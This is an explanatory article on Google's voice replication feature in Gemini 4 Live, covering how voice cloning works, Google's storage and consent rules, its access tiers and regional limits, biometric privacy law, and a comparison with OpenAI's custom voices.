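# Custom voice replication in Google's Gemini 4 Live

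## What Google released in December 2026

Gemini 4 Live is a Google AI model that holds spoken conversations in real time. Google released it on 2 December 2026 alongside Gemini 4 Live Translate, a sister model for spoken translation, and presented both on its blog in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026). The additions for developers included custom voice replication. Voice replication is Google's name for voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them. For example, a hotel chain that builds a telephone assistant on Gemini 4 Live could have it answer in the voice of the chain's founder.

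The launch was mostly about speed, and voice replication was a small part of it. Gemini 4 Live starts replying 0.39 seconds after a person stops talking, compared with just over a second for its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). The figure comes from Google's own tests, as Levytam noted in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (2026), and there is no separate figure for replicated voices. The difference is considerable on the telephone, because a full second of silence is long enough for a caller to wonder whether the line has dropped, while 0.39 seconds could pass for a pause for breath.

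Google also supplied developers with more than 2,000 preset synthetic voices for use with both models. Many developers who want a distinctive voice will presumably find one there and won't need a recording of anyone. Users of the Gemini app, Google's consumer assistant, got new voices with local accents from the United States, Britain, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, described replication as an addition "for developers" and did not list it among the features for app users.

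The model therefore reaches far more people than the replication feature does. McNeal lists the Gemini app, Search Live (the spoken version of Google Search), Samsung's intelligent eyewear and Antigravity (Google's coding tool) among the places to find it. For developers, McNeal also lists the Gemini Live API and Google AI Studio, a website for trying out and building with Google's models. Schwartz reported in *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4* (2026) that Search Live was already running on the new model on launch day. AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026) says that audio glasses using the model were due the following week.

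Gemini 4 Live Translate seems to preserve some of the speaker's voice in the translated speech, but this is separate from custom voice replication, which has its own access conditions. TestingCatalog reported that Google tested several streaming translation models on 1,500 speech segments, and that Gemini 4 Live Translate had the highest "speaker similarity", which normally means how closely the output resembles the original speaker's voice.

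### The technology in brief

Text-to-speech software reads existing text aloud. An audiobook publisher, for example, submits a chapter and gets back a recording of it. Someone wrote everything the voice says, including any promise of a refund.

A live model listens to speech, composes a reply and speaks it at the pace of a conversation. If a patient rings a clinic to move an appointment, for example, the model can ask which day would suit and offer Friday when the patient can't do Thursday, using sentences that nobody at the clinic wrote. Gemini 4 Live can also acknowledge a request straight away and keep talking while it uses other software in the background, such as the clinic's calendar. It accepts audio, images, video and text, and answers in audio and text, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, which summarises the technical data sheet that Google published with the model.

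An application programming interface, or API, is a set of commands through which one program uses another, usually over the internet. The clinic's telephone system sends the caller's speech to Google's computers through the Gemini Live API and receives the spoken reply the same way. The patient never opens a Google product and may not know that Google is involved. Google offers the feature only to developers, but the general public can still hear the replicated voices that developers set up.

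Voice cloning determines how the speech sounds, and it can be used with either text-to-speech or live models. If a novelist records half a minute of her own reading, a text-to-speech model can read her whole novel aloud in her cloned voice. A live model can use the same voice to discuss the novel with a reader, in sentences she never wrote or recorded.

A half-minute sample can be enough because the software has already learned to produce speech from many other voices and uses the sample only to determine which voice to produce. This information is commonly represented as a speaker embedding, a list of numbers computed from a recording that describes how the speaker sounds. The program that computes the list is trained on recordings of many people to produce similar lists for the same person, whatever they say, and dissimilar lists for different people.

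A toy version with three numbers shows the idea. Say that the novelist reading a chapter gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the novelist ordering a pizza gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and her brother reading the same chapter gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The usual measure of closeness treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way. The novelist's two recordings score about 0.98, although she said quite different things in them. Her recording of the chapter scores about 0.32 against her brother's recording of the same words. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of entries, and individual entries don't have to correspond to anything a listener could name, such as pitch or hoarseness.

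In a cloning system built this way, the speech generator receives the embedding along with the words and speaks them in the matching voice. A program can also compare embeddings to test whether two recordings come from one person. This is called speaker verification, and it matters for checking consent. Some cloning systems don't compute an embedding. They take in the reference recording, the sample of speech on which the new voice is modelled, and continue in the same voice. Embeddings are an easy way to picture cloning, but Gemini may work differently.

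### How Google came to the feature

Google sold voice cloning before any Gemini model offered it. For years, creating a custom synthetic voice had required long sessions in a recording studio. In 2025 Google Cloud, the company's computing service for businesses, introduced Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice, a text-to-speech product that needs only about ten seconds of speech to copy a voice. Google restricted it to approved customers.

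The first sign of something similar for Gemini came in January 2026, when the news site TestingCatalog found an inactive option named "Create Your Voice" in AI Studio. According to The Decoder's *Google appears to be preparing voice cloning for Gemini 3 Flash*, clicking it opened a window for recording or uploading audio, but nothing further worked. The option appeared when a user selected a preview model called Flash Native Audio, then tied to Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Native audio" means that the model produces speech itself instead of passing text to a separate text-to-speech program, so the option belonged to Google's conversational line. The Decoder took it as a hint that cloning would arrive with Gemini 3 Flash.

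Voice cloning first became available in the Gemini API through text-to-speech. Google announced Gemini 3.8 Live, its previous conversational model, on 15 September 2026, according to *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026). Eight days later, *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) introduced two models that read scripts aloud, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Flash TTS could recreate a voice from a 30-second sample, after a check that the voice's owner had agreed.

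Google aimed Flash TTS at creative work such as games, audiobooks and podcasts, and Flash-Lite TTS at dubbing and voice agents (software that talks to customers). Constantin attributed voice replication to Flash TTS alone, as did Keverenge (2026) in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, so in September the model that Google recommended for voice agents did not have it. Flash TTS also had a library of more than 2,000 ready-made voices, about as many as the live models gained in December.

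A second voice-making feature, with a confusingly similar name, surfaced on 24 November. *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* (Keverenge and AssembleDebug, 2026) described an unreleased "Create a voice" option for ordinary Gemini users, which works from a written description of the accent, tone and speed they want. This is voice design, which, unlike the option found in January, needs no recording of a person.

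Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December, ten weeks after voice replication appeared in text-to-speech. Developers could already build a conversation in a cloned voice by chaining three programs: one to turn the caller's speech into text, a language model to write the answer, and Flash TTS to read it aloud. But each program adds delay, and the language model receives only a transcript, which omits the caller's tone and hesitation. Gemini 4 Live offers replication in a single model that processes the caller's speech directly and replies within a fraction of a second.

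### What Google has published about replication in the live model

Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's developer products, confirmed "custom voice replication" in a launch-day post about the two new models, which he said were available in the Gemini API "right now". TestingCatalog reproduced the post and added that Google limits replication to Tier 3 projects, the highest of the API's paid usage levels, and requires verification of spoken consent. These conditions are the most specific information in the launch coverage, but they deserve a little caution because TestingCatalog labels the article as drafted with AI assistance and then reviewed by a named editor. McNeal and AlternativeTo mention replication only in passing.

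The coverage also differs on which model has the feature. McNeal and AlternativeTo attribute it to Gemini 4 Live. Kilpatrick's post names both models but gives a single list of improvements, without specifying which model each applies to. A replicated voice could be useful in translation for a speaker who wants to sound the same in every language, but the safer reading is that the feature belongs to Gemini 4 Live.

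Google's more technical material adds little about replication. TrustList's summary of the data sheet covers the model's inputs and outputs, how much it can process at once and which earlier models it builds on. It doesn't mention replication, though the summary may have left it out. Google's developer page *Voice replication* offers two ways to use a copied voice, "persistent voice IDs or stateless client keys". On 24 September 2026, the day after the text-to-speech launch, the developer site listed that page under text-to-speech and had no equivalent in its Live API menu. This was ten weeks before Gemini 4 Live came out, so the listing shows where replication started but not how the live version works.

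Much of the detail in circulation comes from Constantin's September report on text-to-speech: the 30-second sample, the test that the consent recording matches the reference speaker, and the signed metadata attached to replicated speech. Google may well have carried all three over to the live model, and the consent requirement that TestingCatalog reported in December suggests it did. But a live conversation is a stream of sound rather than a finished file, so at least the metadata would have to work differently. The watermark is more likely to have carried over, because Google's September statement covered every clip from its "Gemini Audio models", and Google DeepMind used the same name for the two December releases.

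The persistent voice IDs suggest that a developer can save a replicated voice once and reuse it. The launch reports do not say whether a voice saved for text-to-speech will also work in Gemini 4 Live, or whether the developer has to submit the speaker's recordings again.

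## What voice replication is, and what it is not

A replicated voice is a copy of one person's voice, made from a recording, that can speak words the person never recorded. A program that cuts up a novelist's old radio interviews and rearranges the words isn't replicating her voice, because it creates no new voice and can only use words she said in those interviews.

Voice replication copies only the sound of a voice. If a hotel chain replicates its founder's voice for a telephone assistant, callers hear the founder's timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two singers apart on the same note. The assistant's knowledge and manners come from the model and the developer's instructions, though this is probably less obvious to a caller who has met the founder.

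Even the delivery is partly separate from the voice, at least in text-to-speech. According to *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, Google's guide for developers using the Gemini 3.8 models, developers choose the voice separately from the delivery, which they describe with phrases such as "out of breath" or "sarcastic". Tags in the script can add a laugh or a sob at an exact word. A publisher could therefore have the novelist's replicated voice sob through a deathbed scene even though she recorded only half a minute of calm reading.

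The text-to-speech models accept only text, so they don't work as voice changers. For example, an actor can't perform a scene and have it come out in a novelist's voice with the actor's timing.

### Preset, designed and replicated voices

Most synthetic voices in Gemini involve no replication. The guide lists 30 preset "studio" voices with short descriptions (Kore is "Firm", Puck is "Upbeat"), and a larger library that developers can search by accent, pitch or intended use. A developer who chooses a preset voice such as Kore submits no recording and isn't trying to sound like anyone in particular, though an actor may well have supplied the recordings behind the voice.

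A written description for voice design might specify a warm, deep, cheerful voice that speaks slowly with a Scottish accent, an example from Keverenge and AssembleDebug. For developers using Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech, Google returns a short audio preview and an ID for reusing the voice. Keverenge and AssembleDebug also described voice remixing, a Google tool that changes the pitch, accent or speed of an existing voice based on written instructions.

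Designed and replicated voices both have IDs that begin with "voice_", so a programmer can't tell from the ID whether a voice belongs to a real person. The project's list of voices shows each voice's type, which is "prompted" for a designed voice and "replicated" for a copy.

| Kind of voice | What it starts from | Whom it should sound like | Who decides the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | A choice from Google's list | Nobody the developer has picked | A scriptwriter or a model |
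| Designed | A written description | Nobody in particular | A scriptwriter or a model |
| Replicated | A recording of a person | The person in the recording | A scriptwriter or a model |
| Live translation | Speech as it arrives | The person speaking | The person speaking, through a translation |

By October 2026 the guide listed replication for both Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech models, Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS. Keverenge had mentioned it only for Flash TTS, but Google recommends Flash-Lite TTS for "reliable voice replication" and for voice agents.

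### Why a short sample is enough

Engineers build a speech model by adjusting its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines its output, until it predicts real speech well. One way to copy a voice is to carry on with that training, using many recordings of the person, which produces a separate version of the model for each speaker. Cloning from a short sample leaves the parameters alone. The model instead receives information from the reference recording as an extra input, alongside the text, whenever it speaks. This is conditioning, and one common form of it looks like this:

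P(s | x, r) = P(s₁ | x, r; θ) × P(s₂ | s₁, x, r; θ) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x, r; θ) × …

Here s is the new speech, divided into very short steps s₁, s₂ and so on; x is the text; r is the reference recording; and θ stands for the model's parameters. The model produces each step from the previous steps, the text and the recording. The developer changes the speaker by replacing r, while θ stays the same for every speaker.

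Microsoft's VALL-E, a research system from 2023, is a well-documented example. A separate program first turns sound into codes. Each second becomes 75 steps of eight codes, and every code comes from a list of 1,024, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E takes these codes, a transcript of the sample and the new text, and predicts the codes that would follow if the same speaker went on to read the new text. The coding program then turns the predicted codes back into sound.

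This works because of the training data, which for VALL-E was about 60,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people. One person usually speaks throughout a passage, so a model that predicts such recordings well has to continue in the voice it has been given, even one that was not in its training data.

The 30-second sample that Constantin reported for Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech is ten times as long as VALL-E's three-second one. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, three seconds hold seven or eight words and thirty seconds hold about 75. English has roughly 40 distinct speech sounds, and seven or eight words will miss many of them, so a system with only three seconds must infer how the speaker says the rest. A longer sample leaves less to infer, but half a minute of calm reading shows little about how the novelist shouts, so the model has to base that on how other people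 with similar voices shout.

A sample also captures the acoustics of the room, which VALL-E tended to reproduce. A sample recorded in a tiled bathroom could produce speech that sounds as if it was spoken in one. For systems of this kind, it is better to record in a quiet, furnished room.

Google's guide gives much less detail about Gemini's own method. The main clue is its statement that the Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech models "are trained to anchor on the audio reference first". This is consistent with conditioning, but it does not specify whether the model receives a speaker embedding, a sequence of codes like VALL-E's, or something else.

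In its guide, Google tells developers to leave out instructions such as "do not switch speaker identity", because extra text makes the voice drift more. It also warns against using the delivery field to change a speaker's age, gender or permanent accent. This advice makes sense if the written instructions and the reference recording both influence the voice and can conflict.

Conditioning doesn't change the model's parameters, so adding or removing a voice requires no training run. Once Google deletes the novelist's stored voice, the model retains nothing of her voice unless someone also used her recordings as training data.

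### One voice from upload to expiry

Suppose the novelist's publisher wants her replicated voice for an audiobook made with Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech. The publisher submits the reference recording and a consent recording in which she agrees to the replication. It can do this on the AI Studio website or through the Gemini API.

By default, Google stores the resulting voice and gives the publisher an ID, so the publisher doesn't have to upload the recordings again for each chapter. Each request from the publisher's software contains the passage to read and this ID, which replaces a voice name such as "Kore" or "Puck". The model returns an ordinary audio file.

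The alternative is a voice key, which begins with "voicekey_" and works for seven days. Google doesn't add the voice to the project's stored collection, so the publisher has to store the key. This suits a job with a clear end, such as a single advertisement. After a week the publisher would need a new key, presumably by submitting the recordings again. Keys are available only for replicated voices, and a designed voice always gets a stored ID.

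Google allows each project 200 stored voices, and designed voices count towards the total. A publisher that stores replicated voices for 150 authors has room for 50 designed voices for invented characters. To add more, it would have to delete voices, use keys or open another project.

A stored voice expires a year after its last use, and each use restarts the year. If the publisher finishes the audiobook in March 2027 and never uses the voice again, Google deletes it in March 2028. If the publisher makes one short recording with it every Christmas, the voice never expires. The rule therefore removes unused voices but doesn't limit how long a publisher can keep using someone's voice. The finished audiobook stays on sale after the voice is deleted.

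Remixing a voice also counts as use. Google states this rule for designed and replicated voices together, which suggests that a developer can remix a replicated voice, for example to make the novelist sound older in a chapter set in her heroine's old age.

The models can generate a dialogue between two speakers in a single request, but only with preset voices. If an audiobook includes a conversation between the novelist and her brother in their replicated voices, the publisher must generate each turn separately and join the audio. The speakers' reactions to each other may then sound less natural.

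These rules all apply to text-to-speech. The guide predates Gemini 4 Live, and in it Google distinguishes text-to-speech from speech generated through the Live API, which it describes as meant for "interactive, unstructured audio". The live model may use the same IDs, limit of 200 and expiry dates, but the guide is not evidence that it does.

An older Google guide to the Live API, *Live API の構成オプション* (roughly, "configuration options for the Live API"), describes a choice of 30 preset voices, with Puck as the default. Developers picked a voice by naming it in the settings. A replicated voice's ID could take the place of that name, as it does in text-to-speech. This would be the simplest arrangement for developers, but Google may want different storage rules for a voice used in live conversation.

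### Live translation keeps some of the speaker's voice

Live translation can sound like cloning to the listener. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes an earlier translation model. The developer's program sends it speech in small pieces over an open connection and receives translated speech the same way. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the model preserves the speaker's "intonation, pacing and pitch" and translates without waiting for the speaker to finish.

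Those qualities are only part of a voice. A translator who sounds quite different from the speaker could still copy her rising pitch at the end of a question, or her pause before bad news. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* makes a similar claim about keeping the speaker's "natural tone and rhythm", which is also not a promise that the listener will recognise who is talking.

The claims for Gemini 4 Live Translate cover more than rhythm, since they include a top score for speaker similarity. The Chinese technology site IT Home also reported on 3 December 2026 that the timbre stayed stable. But IT Home gave no figure for the score, which could be the highest in the comparison and still be modest. It attributed the comparison to a third-party benchmark, while TestingCatalog described tests that Google had run, so the result may be less independent than IT Home's wording implies.

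In ordinary use, translation also leaves the speaker in charge of what to say, since it puts her own sentences into another language. The translation guides don't describe a stored copy of her voice that someone else could use later. Replication gives the developer such a copy, so the developer can make the voice speak without its owner taking part.

### When the model writes the words

With an audiobook, the novelist can read the whole script and object to it before the publisher generates any audio. She may still dislike the result.

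A live model composes each reply after the caller has spoken, so the hotel founder can approve the use of a voice and the developer's instructions, such as "never promise a refund", but can't approve the replies in advance. Suppose the line takes 500 calls a day and the assistant speaks for two minutes in each. At 150 words a minute, it would speak 150,000 words a day in the founder's voice, more than most novels contain. Somebody could read a sample of the transcripts, but only after callers had heard the replies.

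Some of what the assistant says will be wrong. IT Home reported that Gemini 4 Live, with its reasoning turned up, scored 79.6 per cent on Tau Voice v2, a test of voice agents, compared with 65.1 per cent for its predecessor. The share of real calls that go wrong could be much lower or higher than the remaining fifth, depending on what callers ask for. A caller who hears the wrong cancellation fee from a preset voice blames the hotel, but may remember the founder saying it if the assistant sounds like the founder.

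Developers could already put model-written words in a cloned voice by chaining a language model to text-to-speech. Unlike a live model, that arrangement produces the reply as text before anyone hears it, so a hotel's software, for example, can search the text for the word "refund" and substitute a safer sentence.

Saboo and Akil (2025), in *A developer's guide to Gemini Live API in Vertex AI*, described the Live API as a move away from "rigid, multi-stage voice systems". They were writing about an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, but the description also applies to its successors. Removing the stages reduces delay, but it also removes a convenient point for checking a response before the caller hears it. A developer could still hold back the audio for a second or two while another program examines a transcript, but the caller would wait longer, which would defeat much of the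 purpose of using a live model.

The live model also affects the delivery. In text-to-speech, a developer can ask for "warm and enthusiastic" and listen to the result before releasing it. In a live call, the model chooses the tone of each reply during the conversation, within any general instructions it has. A guest who calls to complain about a ruined wedding may hear the founder's voice sound deeply sorry or too cheerful, though the founder had no feelings about the complaint.

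Gemini 4 Live can also start talking without being asked. IT Home described a feature called proactive video, in which the model watches a camera or a shared screen and speaks up when the scene changes. IT Home didn't say whether Google allows replicated voices with this feature. If it does, a museum could have a curator's voice start explaining a painting when a visitor stops in front of it, even though the curator didn't choose what the voice says or when it speaks.

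This doesn't make live replication improper. Plenty of people might accept the risk for a better telephone line, much as an employer accepts that staff will sometimes say foolish things on its behalf. But people who let a live assistant use their voice are trusting a model's judgement in conversations that haven't happened yet, rather than agreeing to a particular text as they would for an audiobook.

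### Three borderline cases

If a games studio asks for a gravelly baritone in his seventies with a slow Welsh accent, and players think they recognise a famous actor, this isn't voice replication, because the studio supplied a description and no recording. That would be true even if the studio had rewritten the description twenty times to get closer to the actor. The definition depends on how the studio made the voice, which players can't tell by listening. Under Google's guide, a developer provides reference and consent audio to replicate a voice but only a description to design one, so the design procedure wouldn't involve the actor. Deliberate imitation by description is probably hard for most voices, because it is difficult to describe a timbre precisely in words.

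An impression is harder to classify. Suppose a voice actor does a good imitation of a well-known broadcaster, and a developer submits thirty seconds of it as the reference recording. The actor also supplies the consent recording. By the definition, this is replication of the actor, who is the person in the recording and has agreed to it, but listeners hear the broadcaster, who has not agreed. The model has no access to this difference because it conditions on the sound of the imitation. It will also copy the impression's flaws, so people who know the broadcaster well may notice something off.

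Here the definition gives a correct answer that most people would find unsatisfactory. In honest use, the person whose voice the developer recorded is the person listeners think they are hearing. A consent procedure can cover whose voice was recorded, but impersonation fraud depends on who listeners think is speaking.

A translated call seems at first to meet every part of the definition of voice replication. When a Portuguese engineer calls a supplier in Osaka through Gemini 4 Live Translate, the supplier hears Japanese in a voice fairly similar to hers. The model works from her speech, and she has never recorded any Japanese.

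Google's replication produces a voice that a developer can apply to any words without the original speaker. The developer can keep that voice for seven days with a key, or indefinitely with an ID that is used regularly. The translation documents don't describe a reusable voice like this. It therefore makes sense to call what happens in a translated call "voice preservation" and to keep "replication" for a reusable copy, even if the two turn out to rely on similar technology inside the model.

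The engineer still shares one problem with the hotel founder. If she says the parts can't arrive before May and the model mistranslates this as a promise to deliver in April, the supplier hears that promise in something close to her own voice. She doesn't speak Japanese, so she can't notice the error.

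## Who can replicate a voice, and where

Google offers voice replication in Gemini 4 Live to developers, apparently only those with Tier 3 projects. TestingCatalog and IT Home both reported the Tier 3 requirement, but they probably took it from Google's announcement, so the two reports are little better evidence than one. IT Home also said that Google checks for spoken consent and applies other safeguards.

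A project is the account a developer sets up with Google for one piece of work. It has its own API keys (the passwords a program uses) and is linked to a billing account. A project's tier normally determines how much it can use Google's models, but for voice replication, Google seems to use the tier to decide who gets the feature at all.

The December reports don't give how much a customer must spend to reach Tier 3. In 2025 Google required more than $1,000 in total spending and a wait of at least 30 days after a successful payment, but it may have changed those figures since. Spending on any Google Cloud service counted, so a customer could meet the spending requirement without ever using Gemini. Google also ran automated abuse checks before raising a project's tier, and occasionally refused to raise it.

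People who use the Gemini app choose among preset voices and can't replicate their own. Keverenge and AssembleDebug compared choosing a preset to picking a ringtone in the early 2000s, even after Google had added 66 regional voices. The unreleased "Create a voice" feature wouldn't copy anyone's voice either.

The Tier 3 rule is reported for Gemini 4 Live and may not apply to text-to-speech. Constantin mentioned no spending threshold in September. Keverenge added that the Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech models were also reaching Gemini Notebook, a research tool, and Google Vids, a video editor, but users of those products may not be able to replicate voices. IT Home expects a version called Gemini for Business soon, which could have its own access rules.

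### The developer, the speaker and the caller

If a hotel chain answers calls with a replica of its founder's voice, the chain is the developer and has the contract with Google. The founder is the speaker and supplies the recordings. The caller is a guest, who may never have heard of Gemini. Google's developer terms bind the chain, but not the founder or the guest.

An older version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* required developers to be at least 18 and to use the API for professional or business purposes. It also barred them from building services that people under 18 were likely to use, so a publisher couldn't offer a phone line where children chat with a replica of their favourite author. Because the terms excluded consumer use, a grandmother who wanted to leave her family a talking replica of herself would have needed a company to make it.

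According to a machine-written summary on the website ConductAtlas, Google's terms make the developer responsible for end users' data, including collecting their consent. The summary isn't authoritative, but this arrangement is common. For the hotel chain, it would mean that Google expects the chain to get any permission needed from guests whose speech the model processes.

Google also has a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which applies across its AI products. The December 2024 version bans fraud and the use of personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. It also bans impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure, if the aim is to deceive.

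A criminal who phones the hotel's accounts department in the founder's voice and asks for a payment clearly breaks Google's policy. It's less clear whether the hotel's own line breaks it if the founder has agreed to the copy but the assistant never mentions that it is a machine. Some guests will think they are talking to the founder, but the hotel may not have intended that. The policy also bans passing off AI output as purely human work in order to deceive, but it's doubtful that silence alone counts. Google's policy therefore doesn't clearly require the hotel to begin each call with a disclosure, although the law on labelling AI audio may require one.

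### The regional limits reported in September

In *Gemini 3.8*, an article in the French technology press, Loupia (2026) reported that Google had excluded Europe from the new replication feature in text-to-speech. A longer list of places excluded from replication in AI Studio circulated in September: Illinois, Texas, the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and India. The full list comes from secondary reports, which are weaker evidence than Google's documentation would be, and Loupia's report supports only the European part.

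It isn't clear whether the limits apply to the Gemini API as well as the AI Studio website. Google says its replication page covers the API, which developers can use without the website. If Google blocked replication only on the website, a programmer in Chicago could still replicate a voice through the API. But Loupia described the European exclusion as applying to the feature itself, which suggests that it isn't limited to the website.

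IT Home and TestingCatalog reported the Tier 3 condition for Gemini 4 Live but didn't mention any excluded regions. Google may have dropped the regional limits, or the reports may have left them out, so a developer in Munich can't safely assume that voice replication is or isn't available there.

Whether a voice can be replicated also depends on whose location Google checks. Suppose a developer in Ohio wants to copy the voice of an actor in Chicago for a phone line that people will call from Berlin. Google would allow this if it checked the developer's location but block it if it checked the speaker's, because the actor is in Illinois. To check the speaker's location, Google would probably have to rely on the developer to report it. Neither check would prevent people in an excluded place from hearing a replicated voice.

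### Biometric privacy law

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can identify them, such as a fingerprint or, for the voice, a voiceprint. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) and Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier law (usually called CUBI) both cover voiceprints by name. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers biometric data in general.

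| Law | Main condition for collecting the data | Who enforces it | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA (Illinois) | Written notice and a written release | The person affected, by suing | $1,000 if negligent or $5,000 if reckless or intentional, or actual damages if higher |
| CUBI (Texas) | Notice and consent | The state attorney general | $25,000 per violation |
| GDPR (European Union) | Explicit consent or another listed exception, if the data are used to identify someone | Regulators; individuals can also claim compensation | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

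BIPA is unusual because individuals can sue without showing harm, as the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed in 2019. In 2023 the same court held that every scan counted as a separate violation. Under that rule, a company that took voiceprints from 40 employees without a release and checked each employee's voice 250 times would owe $10 million for 10,000 violations, at $1,000 per negligent violation. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method, which reduces the total to $40,000. A service that took voiceprints from 100,000 speakers in Illinois without releases would still owe $100 million.

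Google's handling of replicated voices in text-to-speech is also hard to reconcile with BIPA, which requires a company to tell the person in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep the data. A short spoken statement of consent doesn't provide this notice by itself. Since 2024 the law has accepted electronic signatures, which can include a sound attached to a written record, so a consent recording might serve as the signature if the speaker had also received proper notice.

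BIPA could also limit how long a voice can be stored. It requires a company to destroy biometric data once the original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. Google's stored text-to-speech voices expire only after a year without use, so a publisher in Illinois could still be using a novelist's voice in 2035 even if she had had no contact with either company since 2027. If the stored voice counts as a voiceprint, the law could require its destruction by 2030 at the latest.

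Individuals can't sue under CUBI, but Texas has enforced it on a large scale. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition. In 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas about $1.4 billion to settle several privacy claims, including one that it had collected voiceprints and face data without consent. Texas has since exempted some work on developing and offering AI systems from CUBI, but not systems used to identify a particular person. In Illinois, Google settled a BIPA case over face grouping in Google Photos for $100 million in 2022.

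Whether voice replication involves a voiceprint is debatable. BIPA doesn't define the word. An ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint, and a system could copy how someone sounds without trying to identify them. The GDPR makes this distinction explicitly. Its special restrictions apply when someone uses biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, and producing an audiobook doesn't obviously have that purpose.

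The consent check that Constantin reported for Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech comes much closer to what biometric law covers, because it is meant to establish whether two recordings come from the same person. This check, which protects people from having their voices copied without permission, may therefore be the step most exposed to that law. Google could avoid the comparison by dropping the check, but that would make the feature easier to abuse.

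ConductAtlas's *Audio Input Data Collection* links recordings made through the Gemini app to BIPA and to the GDPR's rules on biometric data. The page is about what users say to the app, and it doesn't explain why Google would withhold voice replication anywhere.

### Does the law explain the list?

The link between these laws and Google's reported list is an inference, though a strong one for the United States. Illinois and Texas have little in common as markets for synthetic speech, but they are the two states where Google has paid large biometric settlements. Colorado isn't on the list, even though it has required consent for collecting biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, since 2025. Google may be reacting more to the risk of expensive lawsuits than to the wording of the statutes. Individuals can't sue under Colorado's biometric rules, and the state has had no settlement on the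 scale of the one in Texas.

The European entries are also consistent with a concern about voiceprints. The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the European Union, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of turnover. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, so the theoretical maximum would be about $16 billion. Swiss law treats biometric data that identify a person as sensitive, and its fines of up to 250,000 francs generally fall on the individuals responsible. However, Google's API terms have grouped the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland together for other purposes, so the three entries may reflect general caution about European regulation rather than a specific concern about voiceprints.

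India fits least well because its 2023 data protection act has no special category for biometric data, and the act's main duties aren't due to take effect until 2027. India is probably on the list for another reason, perhaps because its courts have been willing to stop companies from cloning famous singers' voices.

If biometric law is the reason for the limits, the live model would presumably have them too, since a statute on voiceprints applies equally to an audiobook and a telephone assistant. Live calls might add to the risk, because the system also processes the caller's voice. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois let a customer go ahead with a BIPA claim alleging that a voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through had extracted a voiceprint from his order. A hotel whose phone line doesn't try to recognise guests has a better defence, but it would still be processing the voices of callers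 who haven't signed a consent form.

Google can't remove this risk through its contract with the developer. It can require the hotel chain to obtain every necessary consent and cover the cost if someone sues. But an employee in Chicago whose voice the chain copied without a proper release hasn't agreed to that contract and could still sue both Google and the chain.

### How OpenAI limits access

OpenAI, whose GPT-Live models also hold spoken conversations, chooses its customers more directly. In its developer guide to custom voices, OpenAI restricts voices made from recordings to "eligible customers", who have to contact its sales team, but doesn't explain what makes a customer eligible. Google took a similar approach with its older Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice. If the Tier 3 reports are right, Google now requires a record of spending instead of individual approval for Gemini 4 Live.

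OpenAI allows each organisation at most 20 voices made from recordings, while Google allows each project 200 stored voices in Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech. OpenAI's limit suits a company that needs a few recognisable voices, but it is too low for a service that lets thousands of users upload recordings.

All OpenAI API customers can create voices from a written description, up to 100 per organisation. The limit includes voices that a customer's app creates for its users, so an app with 5,000 users can't give each of them a different one. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers not to impersonate others, request an imitation of a named person or create children's voices. It also tells them to inform listeners that the speech comes from AI. For voices made from recordings, it refers developers to a separate agreement.

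OpenAI's guide doesn't mention any excluded regions. It provides consent wording in 16 languages, including German, Polish and Hindi, so OpenAI apparently expects some speakers from Europe and India, although a speaker's language doesn't establish where they live. OpenAI also compares the consent recording with the voice sample. If it does accept speakers in places that Google excludes, then biometric law leaves room for companies to judge the same risk differently, and a company that vets each customer may find that risk easier to accept.

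### What restricting access achieves

A spending threshold makes developers easier to identify. By the time a project reaches Tier 3, Google has a payment history and a record of what the project has done. If a victim reports a fraudulent call and investigators can connect the audio to Google, those records could help them identify the developer. Google can also close the account, and the fraudster would have to build up another one to return.

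The delay probably deters casual abuse more than the money does. Someone who wants to prank a colleague this evening won't wait 30 days. A criminal group that hopes to take $50,000 from one company could treat $1,000 as a business expense, and under the 2025 rules it could have spent that money on computing it needed anyway. It could also open the account with a stolen card or in the name of a shell company, so the payment history would identify the wrong person.

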